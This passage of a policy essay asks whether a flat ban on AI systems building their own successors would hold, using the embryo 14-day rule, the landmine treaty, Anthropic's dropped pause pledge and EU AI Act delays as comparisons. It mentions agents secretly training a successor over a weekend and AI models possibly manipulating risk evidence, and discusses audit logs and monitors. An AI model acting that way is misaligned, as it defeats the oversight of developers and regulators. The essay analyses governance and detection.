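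Next, legislators add "without meaningful human oversight". The developer can now let its agents build a model twice as capable in a single step, provided that somebody oversees the work. Suppose the agents propose 400 experiments a day and one engineer approves them during an eight-hour shift, which gives her 72 seconds for each. A court might decide that this oversight isn't meaningful, but the developer would have a plausible argument that it is, especially if she occasionally rejected an experiment.

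The third change is an exception for safety research. The developer no longer needs the engineer if a project's purpose is to make AI safer. Anthropic's agents would have qualified in April 2026, when they studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The developer could also let its agents build a successor that is much better at safety research. That model would probably be better at other research too, and the law doesn't stop the developer from using it for that.

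The legislators then insert "knowingly". Over a weekend, a developer's agents, which were supposed to speed up some training software, also train a successor model. The developer discovers the model only afterwards. Because it did not know about the training, the developer has committed no offence and may keep the model. It also has a reason not to check too often what its agents are doing, although courts frequently treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

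To settle the argument about the engineer, legislators let a regulator define "meaningful human oversight". Until it does, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any oversight fell short, and the developer needs only an engineer who glances at a dashboard. But the regulator could also restore much of the ban by requiring, for example, an hour of review for each experiment. The engineer could then approve eight a day instead of 400, and the developer would have to hire 49 more people or slow down.

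Industry groups ask for time to prepare, so the law takes effect two years after it passes. Until then, the developer may legally run the self-improvement loop with no oversight. If each generation of models takes four months, the developer's agents can build six generations before the law applies. A two-year delay is normal for a law about banks or cars, but the whole process this law was meant to prevent might take less time.

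Finally, the governor refuses to sign a prohibition. Legislators replace "no developer may let an AI system build its successor" with "every developer must publish its policy on letting AI systems build their successors", much as New York replaced its ban on deployment with a duty to publish. The developer publishes a policy that allows its AI systems to do so. Its agents can then lawfully build one successor after another unsupervised, as long as the policy remains public.

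## Is a flat ban easier to defend once it is in force?

A flat ban is hard to weaken gradually, as its supporters hope. But if obeying it becomes much more burdensome, the people it binds may abandon it altogether, provided they have the power to. A ban on AI self-improvement would also be harder to defend because outsiders would rarely see anyone break it.

### Two arguments about rigid rules

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for flat rules in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He was explaining why armies in Europe didn't use poison gas on each other during the Second World War, although both sides had it. He wrote that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". Each side could tell at once if the other had broken the rule, and there was no obvious smaller restriction to fall back on.

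The same reasoning applies to laws. People can easily identify a breach of a flat ban, and every exception visibly weakens it. An official can raise a threshold by 20% and call it a technical update, but one who wants an exception to a ban has to explain in public why something forbidden should now be legal.

The argument against flat rules starts from the same rigidity. When a graduated limit becomes too burdensome to obey, regulators can loosen it and keep the rest, but they can do little with a flat ban except keep it or drop it. American Prohibition went roughly this way. The Volstead Act of 1919 treated any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating, which surprised many people who had expected beer to stay legal. Some of them might have kept defending a ban on spirits. The country repealed national Prohibition entirely in 1933.

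### Fourteen days

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put this limit into law in 1990, with an earlier cut-off if the primitive streak appears first. The streak is a band of cells that forms at about 14 days, after which an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, the 14-day limit came from a 1979 American report, though the United States never put it into law.

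Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations* explains that the committee considered when an embryo might feel pain and when it becomes a single individual, and wanted to let some research go ahead on a very controversial subject. The committee did not claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. It also wanted a limit that anybody could check. "Everyone can count up to 14," Warnock said, "and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). She later defended the limit on the grounds that a fixed rule is harder to erode. Symons, in *Embryo research*, quotes her view that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope.

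The 14-day limit on human embryo research has been in British law for 36 years, and researchers follow it even in countries that have no rules on the subject, as Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day limit should be extended to 28 days* notes. But it has been seriously tested for only about ten of those years, because scientists could not keep an embryo alive for 14 days until 2016, according to Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

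Scientists relaxed their own version of the rule first. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, which many universities and journals follow, had prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days. In May 2021 the society removed that prohibition without setting a longer limit. The new guidelines let a specialised review approve longer experiments case by case, if the law allowed them and the country's public broadly supported them.

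This made no difference in Britain, where the 1990 Act still applied. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that researchers there now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die anyway. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates this research, has recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The government has not changed the law. The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the rule, and in July 2026 the HFEA expected the council's report in the autumn (HFEA, 2026).

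The society dropped the flat rule from its guidelines, but the rule stayed in the Act, most likely because different people had the power to change each one. The society's members are scientists who would benefit from longer experiments, while changing the Act means asking Parliament to vote on human embryos, which few ministers are eager to do.

The proposed reform also shows that legislators can loosen a flat rule by changing its number, if it has one. A 28-day limit is as clear as a 14-day one, and Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Dutch Health Council also recommended 28 days. But Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes the law professor Henry Greely, who wrote in 2016 that he saw no "morally acceptable line after 14 days" for most people. "No AI may build its successor" contains no number, so legislators who found it too strict would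 have to write an exception or repeal it.

Scientists have also made useful embryo-like structures that the ban doesn't clearly cover. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow a structure that resembled a 14-day embryo. Nobody had to defend an exception for it, because lawmakers hadn't anticipated such structures.

### Landmines

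The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. Governments had tried a graduated rule in a 1996 protocol, which is still in force. It lets armies lay these mines if they fence and mark the minefield or if the mines are designed to destroy themselves, usually within 30 days.

*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) points out that China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban. Even so, members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,400 in 2013.

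Casualties have since risen again, to 6,929 in 2025. Half were in two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). This is therefore mostly not a failure by the treaty's members.

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty until 2025, when five did so within a few months, all of them worried about Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 June, and Finland and Poland followed that summer. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland cited its "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Estonia's foreign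 minister wanted "greater flexibility" in choosing weapons (Free Press Journal, *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*).

These withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty were very visible. The governments had to give reasons to every other member, and 101 Nobel laureates appealed in defence of the treaty, as Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) recorded. But having to justify a withdrawal in public deters a government only if the public dislikes the justification. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave by 107 to 0, and Finland's by 157 to 18.

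The withdrawals also went further than the stated reason for them required. The treaty allows no reservations, so a country that wanted mines on one border had to give up all its obligations. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Polish officials have talked of exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. An exception for the Russian border might have kept both countries out of the export trade.

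Ukraine couldn't leave the mine ban treaty during the war, because a withdrawal made in wartime takes effect only when the war ends. It instead declared the treaty suspended, which its terms don't permit, and has been producing mines, including some made on 3D printers.

The treaty's defenders can point out that 162 countries remain in it and that three joined while five were leaving, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). One of the three, Lebanon, joined during a conflict. Norway stayed in the treaty although it also borders Russia.

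Defenders of a flat ban can also question what the graduated rule, the 1996 protocol, accomplished. It still binds all five countries that left the mine ban, and it binds Russia, which has laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale. The protocol has kept its members, but it would be hard to argue that it has protected more people than the ban has.

A commentary on ReliefWeb argues that the withdrawals were meant more to show determination to resist Russia than to add a useful weapon. If so, the ban's fame made leaving it more attractive, because a government that wants to look resolute gets far more attention by leaving a well-known prohibition than by amending a protocol's fencing requirements.

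### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy set graduated requirements backed by a flat rule. The company would adopt stricter safeguards as its models passed set levels of capability, and it would pause if those safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk of weapons development was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those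 with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) of "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, since declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But the people who decide whether a rule has been broken may be the ones who would suffer most from finding a breach. This is a weakness of rules with drastic consequences, and the case for flat bans tends to overlook it.

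Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it made future agreements harder, although he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast".

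Defenders reply that the promise was never unconditional. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, had already doubted that the company would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest than to make a commitment it wouldn't keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

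The reaction supports half of the durability argument. Newspapers covered the lost promise to pause, but few people outside the field noticed another change in the same revision that mattered sooner for self-improvement. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops that requirement and keeps only the higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Few people noticed a similar change in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, about a week before applying it for the first time.

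Despite the attention, Anthropic dropped the promise. It kept the safeguards it already had but gave up the flat rule behind them, as critics of rigid rules would have predicted. The promise was also unusually easy to drop because the company's own board could approve the change, whereas an AI developer can't repeal a statute that way.

### The EU's postponements

The EU's AI Act is a somewhat better test of whether a rule survives lobbying, because it binds companies that have no vote on it. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The same law added flat bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and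 on generating intimate images of people without their consent, as the National Law Review reported.

The flat bans may have survived the amendment more because they were already in force than because they were flat. The amending law kept the existing bans and added new ones, but postponed the graduated duties for high-risk systems. Those duties had not yet begun, and legislators usually find it easier to delay a rule that nobody has had to obey yet. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are also graduated, with stricter requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These had applied since August 2025, and the amending law didn't postpone them.

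The new bans also have few respectable opponents. Hardly any large company wants to argue for an app that undresses people in photographs, whereas the high-risk duties affect banks, hospitals and employers across Europe. When police forces wanted to keep using live facial recognition, the ban on it lost much of its scope. Opponents of a ban on self-improvement would be even more determined, because the ban would forbid work that the richest AI companies consider essential.

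The EU has not repealed the high-risk duties either. If the duties start on time in December 2027, their defenders can say that the rules adapted to pressure and survived, which is the advantage they claim for graduated limits.

### A breach that nobody outside can see

Inspectors can check the embryo limit by using a laboratory's records to count the days since fertilisation. Landmines produce even clearer evidence because they explode in fields and injure people. Campaigners have published an annual report since 1999 on who uses and produces landmines, and they documented Ukraine's breaches without needing its government's permission.

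The public could easily recognize a breach of a flat ban, but someone would have to tell them about it. An AI system that builds its successor does so on a company's servers, and at first nothing changes outside the building. Months later the company might release an unusually good model, but better chips or a clever researcher could also explain that.

The ban on biological weapons shows how long a hidden breach can last. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a flat prohibition with no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.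 No country had left the convention or asked for an exception, so by those measures the ban had seemed durable despite the breach.

Self-improvement also differs from mines and embryos in how quickly the value of an exception can grow. A landmine laid under an exception in 2027 would be about as useful as one laid in 2025. But suppose a law requires people to supervise AI agents that do AI research, except overnight. In the first year, this exception saves a developer some staff costs. If the amount of research the agents finish in a night doubles every four months, the exception is worth eight times as much after a year and 64 times as much after two, even though the law's wording hasn't changed.

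The growing value gives companies a stronger reason each year to defend the exception and ask for a wider one. It also makes cheating more tempting. A developer that suspects a competitor of letting its agents run all day has no easy way to find out and could fall badly behind while waiting for proof.

### Auditors, employees and evaluators

Supporters of a ban can reply that a law can put people in a position to check whether a developer complies. Auditors could read the developer's records, employees could report breaches, and outside evaluators could work inside the company.

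Records that an auditor could use may soon exist anyway. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and to have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. An auditor with access could look for training runs that nobody had approved. But Anthropic also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence, so an auditor would need records that the models couldn't alter.

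Anthropic currently decides most of what outsiders learn. Its policy calls for a public risk report every three to six months, covering any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion of it. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted. Williams and Freund describe this as Anthropic "grading its own homework".

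Employees are the most likely source of news about a breach that management wants to hide. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of violations and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, and Californian law protects employees who raise them. But self-improvement leaves fewer potential witnesses than the Soviet programme, which needed thousands of scientists, any of whom might have defected. A training run can proceed unattended, and the few engineers who know about it may own shares that would lose value if they spoke.

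Embedded evaluators don't have that conflict, as long as the company doesn't pay them or choose what they can publish. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff show that such access is possible, but also that a company can redact most of the important evidence. Redaction would be less of a problem under a flat ban, because an evaluator could report in one sentence that a model trained its successor without approval. Showing that the pace of research has doubled requires publishing measurements that a developer can plausibly call trade secrets.
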